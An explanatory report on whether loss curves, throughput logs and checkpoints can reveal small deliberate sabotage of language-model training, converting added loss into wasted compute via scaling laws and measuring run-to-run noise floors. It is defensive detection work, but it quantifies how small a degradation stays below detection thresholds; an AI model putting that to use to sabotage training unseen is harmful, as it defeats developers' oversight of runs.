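# Whether Loss Curves and Training Records Reveal a Small Deliberate Degradation

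## What a training run records and what counts as a small degradation

To train a large language model, a developer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts text well. Training occupies hundreds or thousands of processors for weeks. During the run, the software records how wrong the predictions are, how fast the machines work, and how well intermediate versions of the model do on tests. Engineers use these records to find faults, most of which are accidental. Someone who can change the code, the data or the machines could also cause harm on purpose and keep it small, so that the run finishes normally but the model is slightly worse than it should be. A degradation is a deliberate change that makes a run waste compute (processor time) or makes its model less capable, either in general or on one kind of input.

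Two training runs of the same recipe without tampering produce slightly different models, so a degradation smaller than that difference looks like normal variation. Most of the public evidence comes from accidental bugs. These can leave the same traces as planted ones, but nobody chose them for being hard to see, so they probably make detection look easier than it would be against a careful opponent.

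### One training step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest phase of training, it learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, published one of the fullest public accounts of this phase in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). The playbook describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 11 trillion tokens, using 384 GPUs (the processors that do this work) for nearly a month.

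A training run repeats one step millions of times. The software takes a batch of text from the training data, about 2.3 million tokens for SmolLM3, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the batch, so better predictions give a lower loss. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A model with a loss of 2 nats gives the right token a probability of about 13.5 percent (as a geometric average), and a model at 1.99 nats gives it about 13.7 percent. That difference of a hundredth of a nat is already slight, and small degradations are measured in thousandths.

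Next the software works backward from the loss to compute the gradient, which shows how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The optimizer, the part of the program that changes the weights, then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Then the next batch comes in.

The learning rate affects how far the weights move, and the learning-rate schedule sets how that rate rises and falls over the run. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face raised the rate over the first 2,000 steps, held it steady, and lowered it over roughly the last trillion tokens. The schedule alone can bend the loss curve. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, plots the loss curve and the schedule together.

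A training run has two sources of randomness, the random seed and the data order. The random seed is the number that starts the program's random-number generator, and it determines, among other things, the model's initial weights. The data order is the sequence in which the model is trained on the text. Data order alone can change how a loss curve looks. When Hugging Face switched to a new data loader, the loss became noisier because the loader read consecutive passages from the same document. A single long, poor-quality code file could therefore fill a whole batch. Shuffling the passages fixed the problem.

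After pretraining, many developers continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and each update makes answers that earn a reward more likely. In ZGCM-1's training, a mathematics answer earned a reward if it was correct, and a program earned one in proportion to the tests it passed. At this stage, the reward curve matters more than next-token loss.

### The records

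The training loss is one number per step, and it fluctuates because every batch contains different text, so ZGCM-1's plot overlays a 200-point moving average on the raw values. The held-out loss, or validation loss, is the same measure on text that the model never trains on. If every measurement uses the same text, differences between batches don't cause fluctuations in the held-out loss.

The gradient norm is the overall size of the update signal at one step. A sudden spike in it usually means bad data or numerical trouble. The dashboard in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an account of further training for DeepSeek's V4 models, logs it every 500 steps beside the loss, a count of invalid numbers and the share of the hardware's capacity in use. Throughput is the number of tokens a job processes per second. Hugging Face expected 13,500 to 14,000 for SmolLM3 and treated any lasting deviation as a red flag.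 (The figure must be per GPU: 11 trillion tokens in 30 days on 384 GPUs comes to about 11,000 per second each, downtime included.)

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and training state from which a run can resume after a crash. Engineers can also run benchmarks on checkpoints to evaluate the model during training, but these evaluations are infrequent. For Steerling-8B, the model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the developers logged validation loss continuously but ran their five benchmarks only every 50 billion tokens, which gave 24 readings in a three-week run. Benchmark scores also fluctuate between checkpoints, so a single low score is weak evidence that the model has become worse. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) tracked several tasks across checkpoints and found that scores improved in the long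 run but rose and fell inconsistently in the short run. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports far more variance in task results than in validation loss.

Some teams also keep records of the training data. During the training of a small Tamil model, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the monitor compared hashes of the data files, which change if a single byte changes, with those taken at launch, and they matched every time. The team also found a gap in its record-keeping. For most of the run, it copied checkpoints to a safe place but left the per-step metrics and logs on the training machine. A log that exists only on a suspect machine is poor evidence because whoever controls the machine can alter the log.

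People do most of the reading of training records. The SLAI T-Rex dashboard only informs the developers and cannot stop or adjust a run. When an interviewer asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team what their days were like after launch, one of them answered "Definitely a lot of watching loss curves", according to Lockwood's notes on the conversation in *GPT-4.5*.

### Four kinds of damage

With **slower steps**, each update teaches the model as much as it should but takes longer, so a fixed amount of machine time allows fewer updates. ZGCM-1's engineers noticed a mild slowdown after they resumed a job: the rate of useful computation fell from 585 to 554 trillion operations per second on each GPU, about 5 percent. Clearing unused memory every 100 steps restored it. The loss added by such a slowdown can be calculated, and it is often smaller than the slowdown suggests.

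**Less learning per step.** The machines run at full speed, but each update improves the model less. This happened by accident to SmolLM3. The model was too large for one GPU, so the software split its weights across pairs of GPUs, and a bug gave both halves the same random seed, which left their starting weights correlated. For two days the loss fell smoothly and the logs looked normal. At about 1 trillion tokens, evaluations showed the model doing worse than SmolLM2, an older model with 1.7 billion parameters, had done at the same point in its training. Hugging Face fixed the seeds and restarted the run, and it recorded 46,080 GPU-hours under reset and debugging. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system Amazon uses to check training software, reports a more severe case in which 92 percent of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old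 value while the loss looked normal.

A training run can be fast and lower its loss efficiently but still produce a less capable model, because the loss depends on the text as well as on the model. Hugging Face points out that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because encyclopedia prose is easier to predict, but the resulting model isn't necessarily more capable. The harm can also occur after the last training step. Wen and colleagues found two training frameworks that dropped a table of weights when they exported one finished model, and no training record covers the export.

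**Damage can be confined to one topic or trigger.** The model does badly on one subject, or only when a particular phrase appears, and well on nearly everything else. The overall loss barely changes because it is an average over all the held-out text. If the subject makes up 1 percent of that text, a rise of a tenth of a nat there raises the overall loss by a thousandth of a nat. While Hugging Face was preparing SmolLM3 for use as an assistant, a bug deleted every system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the training data. No benchmark had revealed the bug, and the team discovered it by chatting with the model.

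Faults that neither stop a run nor raise a warning are common. Of the 61 problems that Wen and colleagues found in training setups for five recent models, 32 were silent in this sense. Their checks on whole runs were the first to find 21 of the 61, but only one of those 21 was silent. A loss curve can show more than these checks caught, because they tested whether a run followed its recipe and trained stably, and ignored the value of the loss. One run passed even though its loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, which anyone who knew the correct value would have noticed at once. The software had loaded part of the model with rows and columns swapped.

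### Who could cause it

An insider could tamper with a training run, and ByteDance alleges that one did. In October 2024, the company confirmed that it had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with its model training (Fortune, 2024). It then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) over code tampering in June and July of that year, though it maintained, according to TechNode (2024), that official projects were unaffected. An attacker could also compromise a dependency, meaning outside software that the training code relies on. On April 30, 2026, attackers used the publisher's hijacked account to release two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a popular training library (Sonatype, *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*). That code stole credentials (Paganini, 2026, *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain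 security*), but any such package runs inside the training job. Someone who services or administers the machines could alter the machines themselves, and the result might look like an ordinary hardware fault.

### Detection as a test

Suppose a driver suspects that someone is siphoning a little gasoline from the car. The only record is fuel use per tank, which varies between 6.5 and 7.5 liters per 100 kilometers with traffic, weather and load in weeks without theft. The theft would add 0.2 liters to that figure. An alarm set to go off above 7.2 would produce many false alarms. Raising the threshold to 8 would prevent almost all of them, but the driver would almost never catch this thief.

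The extra 0.2 liters is the signal, and the ordinary variation is the noise floor. The false-alarm rate is the share of weeks without theft in which the alarm goes off. The power of the test is the chance that the alarm goes off when a theft of a given size is taking place. Moving the threshold improves one only by worsening the other. To improve both, the driver has to reduce the noise, for instance by averaging twenty tanks or comparing only highway trips. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest theft that the alarm catches with a stated power at a stated false-alarm rate. A claim that some record "would show" a degradation means little without a stated power and false-alarm rate.

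Some faults change the loss far more than run-to-run noise does. In one case that Wen and colleagues describe, a resumed run lost its optimizer step count, and its loss differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7 percent. Repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02 percent, so the largest difference caused by the fault was 185 times the largest caused by noise. That noise level applies to repeats of the same job, though, and runs that also differ in seed or data order vary more.

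False alarms pile up when people look often. A team that checks six records daily for a month makes 180 checks, and at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent it should expect about two alarms in a perfectly healthy run. Each one costs time: Wen and colleagues cite a production platform where diagnosing an escalated failure took 34.7 hours on average. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team said that things which looked really bad turned out fine about half the time, and one of them added that with a lower share they would not be looking closely enough. (That half is a share of alarms. It gives no false-alarm rate, which would require knowing how many checks raised no alarm at all.)

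### Why a frontier run is hard to test

To measure a noise floor, someone has to repeat the run. This is affordable for a small model. Pretraining *Agaram 2.5B* took 149 hours and cost about $4,765, so ten repeats would cost less than $50,000. SmolLM3 took 276,480 GPU-hours, and even one repeat would have doubled that. Frontier developers spend far more on compute. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. A developer makes its largest run only once, so there is no second run to show how much of the result was due to chance.

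To judge a large training run, developers fall back on runs that resemble it. OpenAI made several very large trial runs before GPT-4.5. Hugging Face ran more than 100 small experiments for SmolLM3, which together with debugging used 161,280 GPU-hours, more than half as many as the main run. But a smaller run may not trigger a fault that appears in the full one. Within hours of the start of SmolLM3's main run, throughput collapsed, which had not happened in any of the experiments. Part of the cause was a data index that grew with the planned number of steps, and the experiments had been too short for it to cause trouble. Older models are also imperfect comparisons because the software changes between generations. OpenAI's chief system architect said that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on precisely the system it had used for GPT-4.

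A comparison run can also have the same fault it is meant to reveal. SmolLM3's seeding bug was also present in the 3-billion-parameter experiments, whose results had seemed reasonable because they were all off in the same way. SmolLM2 had fit on a single GPU and didn't need to be split across several, so its old checkpoints were free of the bug, and comparing against them revealed it.

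## How much loss a given waste of compute adds

A run that wastes part of its compute produces roughly the same model as an efficient run with less compute. To judge whether a training record could show the waste, an engineer needs to know how much the final loss rises when a run loses, say, 1 percent or 10 percent of its compute. Developers already have a formula for this, which they use to decide how large a model to train.

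### The loss law

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A short formula described the losses these models reached:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the final loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to the results of many runs. The term A/N^α is the loss from the model being too small, and B/D^β is the loss from training on too little text. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss. A and B set the size of the terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

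E is the irreducible loss, or floor, which would remain even for an infinitely large model trained on infinite text. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) follows Hoffmann in equating E with the entropy of natural text. Human writing is partly unpredictable, so no model can give every next token a probability of 1.

Hoffmann's team got its constants slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs from the colored dots in a published chart, dropped five outliers and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the original paper had rounded its constants too coarsely. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01,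 B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed the original study's main advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens.

The formula describes only finished runs, in which the learning rate has come down on schedule. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, left mid-run losses out of three of their four experiments because a checkpoint saved before the learning rate falls is not comparable with a finished model that saw the same number of tokens. The constants also depend on the architecture, the text and the training settings, so a developer has to fit its own, and the values above are an example.

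### From lost compute to added loss

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute for a run is C = 6ND. With C fixed, a larger model gets fewer tokens. The best split is the one at which 1 percent more parameters would lower the loss exactly as much as 1 percent more tokens:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and minimizing the loss over N shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). The two terms of the reducible loss are proportional to N^(−α) and D^(−β), so both shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)), and so does their sum.

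Write γ for αβ/(α+β), R for the reducible loss and s for the share of compute that a run loses. Then:

added loss = R × [(1 − s)^(−γ) − 1]

For small losses this is close to γ × R × s. Solving for s turns an observed rise in loss, ΔL, back into compute:

s = 1 − (1 + ΔL/R)^(−1/γ)

This s is the compute-equivalent loss, the share of training compute whose removal would raise the final loss by the observed amount. It lets us compare all faults that raise the average loss, even those that waste no machine time.

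The derivation assumes that a developer with less compute would have trained a slightly smaller model. But the developer fixes the model's size before the run starts, so lost compute only reduces the number of training tokens. Near the best split between model size and tokens, this makes little difference, because a small cut in compute raises the loss by about the same amount whichever of the two it reduces. In the example below, the two calculations differ by less than two percentage points even when the run loses about half its compute.

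### A worked example

Take a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla, after which people usually name the law. Its compute is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the terms are:

- model size: 482.01/(7 × 10^10)^0.3478 = 0.0815 nats
- data: 2085.43/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658 = 0.0752 nats
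- reducible loss: 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 0.157 nats
- total loss: 1.8172 + 0.157 = 1.974 nats

The run's split of compute between model size and data is close to optimal. At the exact optimum, multiplying each loss term by its exponent would give equal values, and here the values are 0.0283 for model size and 0.0275 for data. The combined exponent γ is 0.3478 × 0.3658/0.7136, or about 0.178.

Wasting 1 percent of the run's compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.99^(−0.178), or 1.0018, which adds about 0.0003 nats. Wasting 10 percent multiplies it by 1.019 and adds about 0.003 nats, which lowers the geometric average of the probability the model assigns to the right token from 13.89 to 13.85 percent. Even wasting half the compute adds only about 0.021 nats.

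At this scale, a loss difference of 0.001 nats corresponds to about 3.5 percent of the compute. Small degradations are therefore hard to see, because a saboteur who wastes a tenth of the compute raises the final loss only in the third decimal place.

### The conversion table

Engineers often give differences between runs as a percentage of the total loss. For the same 70-billion-parameter run, these percentages convert as follows.

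| Rise in total loss | Thousandths of a nat | Compute-equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.4 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 7% |
| 0.25% | 4.9 | 16% |
| 0.6% | 11.8 | 34% |
| 1% | 19.7 | 49% |

The percentages on the left look harmless because the floor, which wasted compute doesn't change, makes up 92 percent of the total loss. Wasting 10 percent of the compute raises the reducible loss by 1.9 percent but the total loss by only 0.15 percent.

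The added loss in the first row matches the noise between Wen and colleagues' repeats of a single job. If that were the only noise, a waste of a few percent would be detectable, but differences in seed and data order add more, so the smallest detectable waste is larger and appears further down the table.

The conversion also works for damage unrelated to speed. In the earlier example, damage to one subject raised the average loss by a thousandth of a nat, which is equivalent to wasting 3.5 percent of the compute. This figure measures only how visible the damage is in the average loss. The model could be much worse at that subject than a 3.5 percent cut in compute would make it.

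### Why larger runs are harder to protect

The added loss is roughly γ × R × s, so it shrinks in proportion to the reducible loss, R. When compute is divided well between parameters and tokens, each tenfold increase cuts R by about a third. The same percentage of waste then adds about a third less loss, although it uses ten times as much machine time.

For a run with 100 times the compute of the example, the law gives a reducible loss of 0.069 nats. Wasting 10 percent of that run's compute adds 0.0013 nats, compared with 0.003 in the example. A 0.1 percent rise in total loss now corresponds to wasting 14 percent of the compute instead of 7 percent, and a 0.6 percent rise corresponds to wasting 57 percent instead of 34 percent. A defender with the same measurement precision can therefore miss about twice as large a share of a compute budget that is 100 times larger.

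Zhao and Ren (2026) invert the power law in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* and show that halving the reducible loss multiplies the required resource by 2 to the power of one over the exponent. With γ = 0.178, the factor is about 49. Because loss changes so slowly with compute, wasting a small fraction of the compute adds very little loss.

To detect waste as reliably in larger runs, a defender would have to reduce measurement noise at least as fast as the reducible loss falls. Larger runs might be less noisy, but the loss law doesn't predict whether they are, because it describes the expected loss, not the spread around it.

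### Models trained far past the optimum

Many developers train a small model on far more text than it would get under the best split, because a small model is cheaper to run afterward. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 tokens per parameter. Under the refitted law, the optimum is about 20 tokens per parameter.

For those numbers, the example constants give a model-size term of 0.244 nats and a data term of only 0.035. The reducible loss is larger than Chinchilla's, but more tokens could remove only an eighth of it. Losing 10 percent of the tokens adds about 0.0014 nats to the loss. It would add about 0.0036 nats in a run that divided the same compute well between model size and data.

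The table is therefore too optimistic for such a model. A 0.1 percent rise in total loss corresponds to about 15 percent of the training tokens, compared with 7 percent of compute in the table, and a 0.6 percent rise corresponds to more than half of the tokens. The general formula for s also doesn't apply, because it assumes a balanced split. For a heavily trained model, the calculation should change only the data term.

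Heavy training means that wasted steps add little to the loss, but it doesn't reduce the effect of faults that shrink the model's effective size. If a bug made a tenth of SmolLM3's parameters useless, the law would predict a rise in loss of about 0.009 nats, more than six times the rise from losing a tenth of the tokens.

These estimates extrapolate the law a long way. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard formula is least accurate where parameters and tokens are most out of balance. Bryant and Liu refitted published runs with up to about 640 tokens per parameter, far fewer than SmolLM3 had. Even so, the alternative law proposed in *Skaling* gives nearly the same estimate for the lost tokens, 0.0012 nats instead of 0.0014. The two laws disagree much more about the 70-billion-parameter run.

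### How much depends on the floor

Videau and colleagues, who work at Meta, fitted two formulas to the same set of their own training runs. One was the standard law. The other raises the sum of the model-size and data terms to a power k, so that extra data helps a large model more than a small one:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

When k = 1, the formula reduces to the standard law. The best fit had k = 0.31 and a floor of 1.14 nats, down from 1.75. In the conversion, γ becomes k × αβ/(α+β), and the rest stays the same.

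The next table repeats the 0.6 percent row for a run with the example's compute, divided between parameters and tokens as each fit recommends. Videau and colleagues printed their constants to two digits, so their rows are approximate.

| Fit | Floor E (nats) | Reducible loss (nats) | Compute-equivalent loss of a 0.6% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.16 | 34% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original constants | 1.69 | 0.22 | 28% |
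| Videau and colleagues, standard law | 1.75 | 0.22 | 27% |
| Videau and colleagues, with k | 1.14 | 0.61 | 15% |

The last two rows come from the same training runs, yet their results differ by nearly a factor of two. With a lower loss floor, more of the loss can still be removed by training, so wasting the same amount of compute raises the loss more, and a given rise in loss corresponds to a smaller waste. If the 15 percent figure is right, defenders are much better off than the main table suggests.

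The disagreement comes almost entirely from extrapolation. At 10^20 operations, well inside the range of the fitted runs, both formulas give a loss of 2.67 nats, and they predict that wasting 1 percent of compute adds 1.5 and 1.6 thousandths of a nat. The example run is about 600 times larger than the largest run in the fit. At that size, wasting 1 percent adds 0.37 thousandths of a nat under one formula and 0.65 thousandths under the other.

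Some evidence supports the version with k. On three held-out runs of about 10^22 operations, its loss predictions were off by 0.7 percent on average, against 5.2 percent for the standard law. But on the original Chinchilla measurements, Videau and colleagues found that the two formulas were about equally accurate and their floors were much closer, at 1.91 and 1.85. The lower conversion rate may therefore hold for Meta's recipe but not for DeepMind's.

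The low floor also doesn't show how predictable text really is. Videau and colleagues point out that k and E can make up for each other, because none of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off. Bryant and Liu call the floor the hardest constant to pin down, because it takes runs that are large in every respect at once. For one published set of runs, their own formula fitted best with a floor of zero, but the 95 percent interval reached 2.17 nats. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) reports fits of the usual form to curves whose true floor was zero, and the fitted floor's share ranged from 1 to 98 percent depending on the curve's shape.

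A wrong floor also distorts the exponents. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) left the floor out of a fit to six public models, the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) compared assumed floors of 1.55 and 1.85 and found that the choice mainly rescaled one exponent without meaningfully changing the other coefficients. These errors partly cancel, because a fit with a lower floor has a larger R and usually a smaller γ, and the conversion of small losses depends only on the product of R and γ. The errors cancel less well far beyond the data. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) compared fits that matched four sets of runs equally well and found that the compute they predicted for a given target loss could differ by a factor of 14 to 146.

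The product γ × R is the slope of the loss against the logarithm of compute. A developer can measure it without knowing E, such as by training a second model with half the compute and comparing the final losses. For the example's budget, the two fits by Videau and colleagues predict gaps of about 27 and 46 thousandths of a nat, a large enough difference to show which conversion is more accurate. But if the full-size run is the suspect one, a degradation would raise its loss, narrow the gap and make the slope look too shallow. The developer can avoid this by comparing two smaller runs that don't share the fault, then extrapolating the slope a short way to the full budget.

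## How much identical runs differ

A rise of 0.003 nats in the final loss could mean that a run wasted a tenth of its compute, or it could fall within the noise floor, the normal variation between runs of the same recipe with different random seeds. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation of the final losses, which is roughly the typical distance of a run from the average. If the losses follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the runs land within one standard deviation of the average and about 95 percent within two.

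### Measured spreads

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a 300-million-parameter model in five separate runs on the same 200 million tokens of web text. Their best settings for this size go through the text 16 times. The final losses of the five runs had a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much less variation between runs in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* They tested whether training improves when the rows of a weight matrix have to stay perpendicular to one another, and found that it mostly doesn't. They had to measure the noise to support a claim of no benefit, so they trained nearly every configuration with three seeds. In nine sets of three runs at 360 million parameters, the standard deviation was between 0.0004 and 0.0014 nats.

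The table pools their variants by model size and training length, on the assumption that all variants are equally noisy. The last row is rougher because it comes from the published intervals for differences between variants.

| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Runs | Standard deviation (thousandths of a nat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 300 million | 0.2 billion, 16 passes | 5 | 8.2 |
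| Hu and colleagues | 360 million | 14 billion | 9 | 1.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | 360 million | 29 billion | 9 | 0.9 |
| Hu and colleagues | 360 million | 55 billion | 9 | 0.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | 9 | 0.3 |
| Hu and colleagues | 3.1 billion | 124 billion | 15 | about 0.4 |

Kim's runs spread at least seven times as widely as Hu's, although the models are nearly the same size. Kim's recipe repeats a small amount of text many times and uses 16 times the usual weight decay (which pulls the weights toward zero during training), and either could explain the wider spread. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that a noise floor measured on another recipe applies to its own.

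The loss law doesn't establish whether larger runs are less noisy, but in Hu's data they are, at least up to 1.3 billion parameters, where the spread is about a third of that at 360 million. The larger model's loss also responds less to compute, but this difference is smaller than the difference in noise. When Hu and colleagues doubled the number of training steps from their shortest setting, the loss fell by 0.062 in the smaller model and 0.045 in the larger one. One standard deviation of noise therefore equals the effect of changing the number of training steps by about 1.3 percent at 360 million parameters and about half a percent at 1.3 billion. The measured spread doesn't fall further between 1.3 and 3.1 billion parameters, but the estimates are too rough to show whether the true spread does.

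These estimates are rough because a few runs can't determine a standard deviation precisely. If the losses follow a bell curve, the 95 percent confidence interval for Kim's 0.0082 is 0.005 to 0.024. With three runs, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Pooling runs narrows the range considerably. All 27 of Hu's runs at 360 million parameters together give 0.0009, with a range from 0.0007 to 0.0014.

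Another measurement comes from GASLoC, a method for training over slow connections in which each copy of the model exchanges weights with a few others instead of with all of them. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) introduced the method. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), a study of a related method, reports that with 134 million parameters, 16 copies and four seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.011 nats across the methods and settings compared. Since this is a maximum, most settings probably varied less.

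Cagnasso and colleagues used one seed per configuration because of the cost, and they round losses to two decimal places, which hides differences of a few thousandths. Single runs are common practice. Hu and colleagues point to two recent comparisons of training methods, on models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, that used one run per method.

### Outliers

A standard deviation describes ordinary runs well but tells us little about rare bad ones. To study those, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training of Pythia, an open family of language models, with new seeds. It added nine runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 45 new runs, or ten per size including the originals. Each run took 143,000 steps on a collection of 300 billion tokens.

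Most runs of the same size reached similar accuracy. The exceptions were two runs at 410 million parameters, which also had loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss) even though nobody had tampered with them. The team found them by comparing each run's accuracy on four tasks with the average of its ten sibling runs and looking for results more than two standard deviations away.

If 2 runs in 50 go wrong like this, three baseline runs have an 88 percent chance of including no such run. The baselines then make the recipe look steadier than it is, and a bad production run looks like sabotage. Hu and colleagues also had one of their three seeds for a 1.3-billion-parameter variant diverge, and they reported the other two. When a run ends badly after a visible spike, the spike at least gives investigators a possible explanation.

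The largest set of repeats that van der Wal and colleagues mention is ten 7-billion-parameter models, which another team trained on 210 billion tokens each. Frontier models are far larger, so any estimate of a frontier run's noise floor is an extrapolation.

### Why the noise is hard to remove

Fixing either the initial weights or the order of the data reduced the noise only slightly in runs by Kim and colleagues. Their software reproduced a run exactly when nothing changed, so these were the only two sources of randomness. The standard deviation was 0.0082 nats when both varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

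Either source alone produced nearly the full spread. If the two sources acted independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) would add up, so varying both would have produced a spread of about 0.0105, and fixing one would remove roughly half of the variance. Five runs per condition are too few to rank the two sources, but the results fit the explanation, supported by other experiments, that training amplifies small differences so strongly that their source hardly matters.

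In 2021, Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit in a network's starting weights and found that the resulting runs disagreed in their predictions as much as runs with different seeds. Jordan (2023) repeated the experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* and confirmed the result, but found that it depends on how long the training lasts. The finding may explain why some earlier studies concluded that the initial weights mattered more than the data order, while others concluded the reverse.

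If two runs differ slightly in one weight, their predictions on the next batch also differ slightly, and so do their gradients and the resulting updates to all the weights. Each step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so after many thousands of steps the runs have different weights throughout, even though they may be equally good. Rounding can also start this process, because processors that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different sums.

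As a result, using the same seed for a suspect version of the training code and a trusted one doesn't cancel the noise when comparing them. In six of Hu's comparisons, a variant and its control used the same three seeds. If sharing a seed removed noise, the differences within pairs would vary less than differences between unrelated runs. On average, they varied almost exactly as much. The standard deviation was 1.21 thousandths of a nat for the pairs, compared with the 1.23 expected from the two groups' separate spreads. Changing the recipe therefore introduced about as much noise as changing the seed. Six comparisons with three seeds each can't rule out a small benefit from sharing seeds, but they show no large one.

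Exact reproducibility therefore helps only when the code stays the same. In that case, any difference between two runs, however small, is a fault. Once a legitimate change alters the rounding, the engineer has to go back to comparing averages over several runs.

### True differences and luck on the test set

Part of the measured spread comes from the choice of held-out data rather than from differences in model quality. A held-out set is a finite sample of text or images, and one model can score better than another because the sample happens to suit it. Jordan separated this luck from true differences in quality, using image classifiers because they take little enough compute to train in very large numbers.

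He trained a small network 60,000 times at each of four training lengths on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. After the longest training, the networks correctly classified an average of 94.42 percent of the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. Some networks scored above 95 percent.

Nearly all of the best-scoring runs' advantage came from luck rather than from being better models. Jordan divided the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of the runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points.

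To estimate the remaining true difference, he first calculated how much the scores would vary if every network had the same underlying quality and made its mistakes independently from image to image. For each image i, let ε_i be the share of runs that get it wrong. With n images, the variance of the test score would then be

(1/n²) × Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

The calculated standard deviation is 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Subtracting the calculated variance from the observed variance, with a small correction for n, leaves the variance in true quality. Jordan estimates the standard deviation of true quality at 0.033 points, less than a quarter of the observed standard deviation.

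By contrast, almost all of the spread was real for networks that had gone through the data only four times. Their observed standard deviation was 0.56 points and the true one was 0.52. Unstable training also produces real differences. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an older language model, the true spread was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger.

These figures measure accuracy, so they don't carry over to language-model loss, but the principle does. Suppose that the losses of two equally good language models on a single token typically differ by 0.5 nats, with no pattern from token to token. Averaged over 4 million tokens, the size of the held-out set that Kim and colleagues used, the difference shrinks to 0.5/√4,000,000, or 0.00025 nats. The real error is larger because neighboring tokens are related. It hardly matters for a spread of 0.008, but it could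 account for most of the 0.0003 spread among Hu's larger models. In that case, a larger held-out set would lower the noise floor with little extra compute, though it wouldn't remove true differences between runs.

The evaluation also has to be repeatable. When Hu and colleagues remeasured the loss of their finished 360-million-parameter models, the results differed from the recorded ones by up to 0.0018 nats, twice the pooled standard deviation between seeds, even though the weights had not changed. A team that compares a loss recorded last year with a new measurement may be seeing a difference in the evaluation rather than in the models.

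The choice of test data matters even more. Jordan found that true differences between runs grow when the test images differ in kind from the training images. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary test set of ImageNet, a large image collection, but 0.257 points on a set of sketches of the same objects. Hu's language models behaved the same way. They were trained on C4, a collection of web pages that excludes every page with a curly bracket, and therefore most code. Three seeds of the control differed by at most 1.5 thousandths of a nat on held-out C4 text, by 7 to 9 thousandths on other web text, and by 59 to 106 thousandths on code, mathematics and scientific papers. A developer that checks for damage on a kind of text its model rarely saw in training should expect a noise floor dozens of times higher than on text like the training data.

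### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of its training code produces worse models than a trusted version. It trains n models with each version and compares the average losses. Let s be the standard deviation of the loss between runs and d the smallest rise in loss that the developer wants to detect.

The difference between two averages of n runs has a standard deviation of s × √(2/n). For a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, with an alarm only when the new version looks worse, the developer sets the threshold at 1.645 of these standard deviations. To catch a true rise of d with 80 percent power, d must lie another 0.842 standard deviations above the threshold. Setting d equal to 2.487 × s × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

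n = 12.4 × (s/d)²

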